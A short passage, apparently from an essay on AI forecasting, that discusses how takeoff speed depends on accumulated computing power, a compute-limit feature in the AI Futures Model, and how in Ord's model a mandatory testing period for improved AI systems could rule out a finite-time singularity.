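Kokotajlo has suggested that a later takeoff could be much faster, because more computing power will have accumulated by then. For the same reason, growth could resume at a much faster rate after a pause if chip production continued during it. The AI Futures Model has been able to simulate limits on computing power since its August update, but users have to choose the policy themselves.

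In Ord's model, regulation could rule out a finite-time singularity by setting a minimum generation time. For example, a law could require a month of testing before a company used any improved AI system in its own research, but the law would have to cover every channel of feedback and companies would have to obey it.
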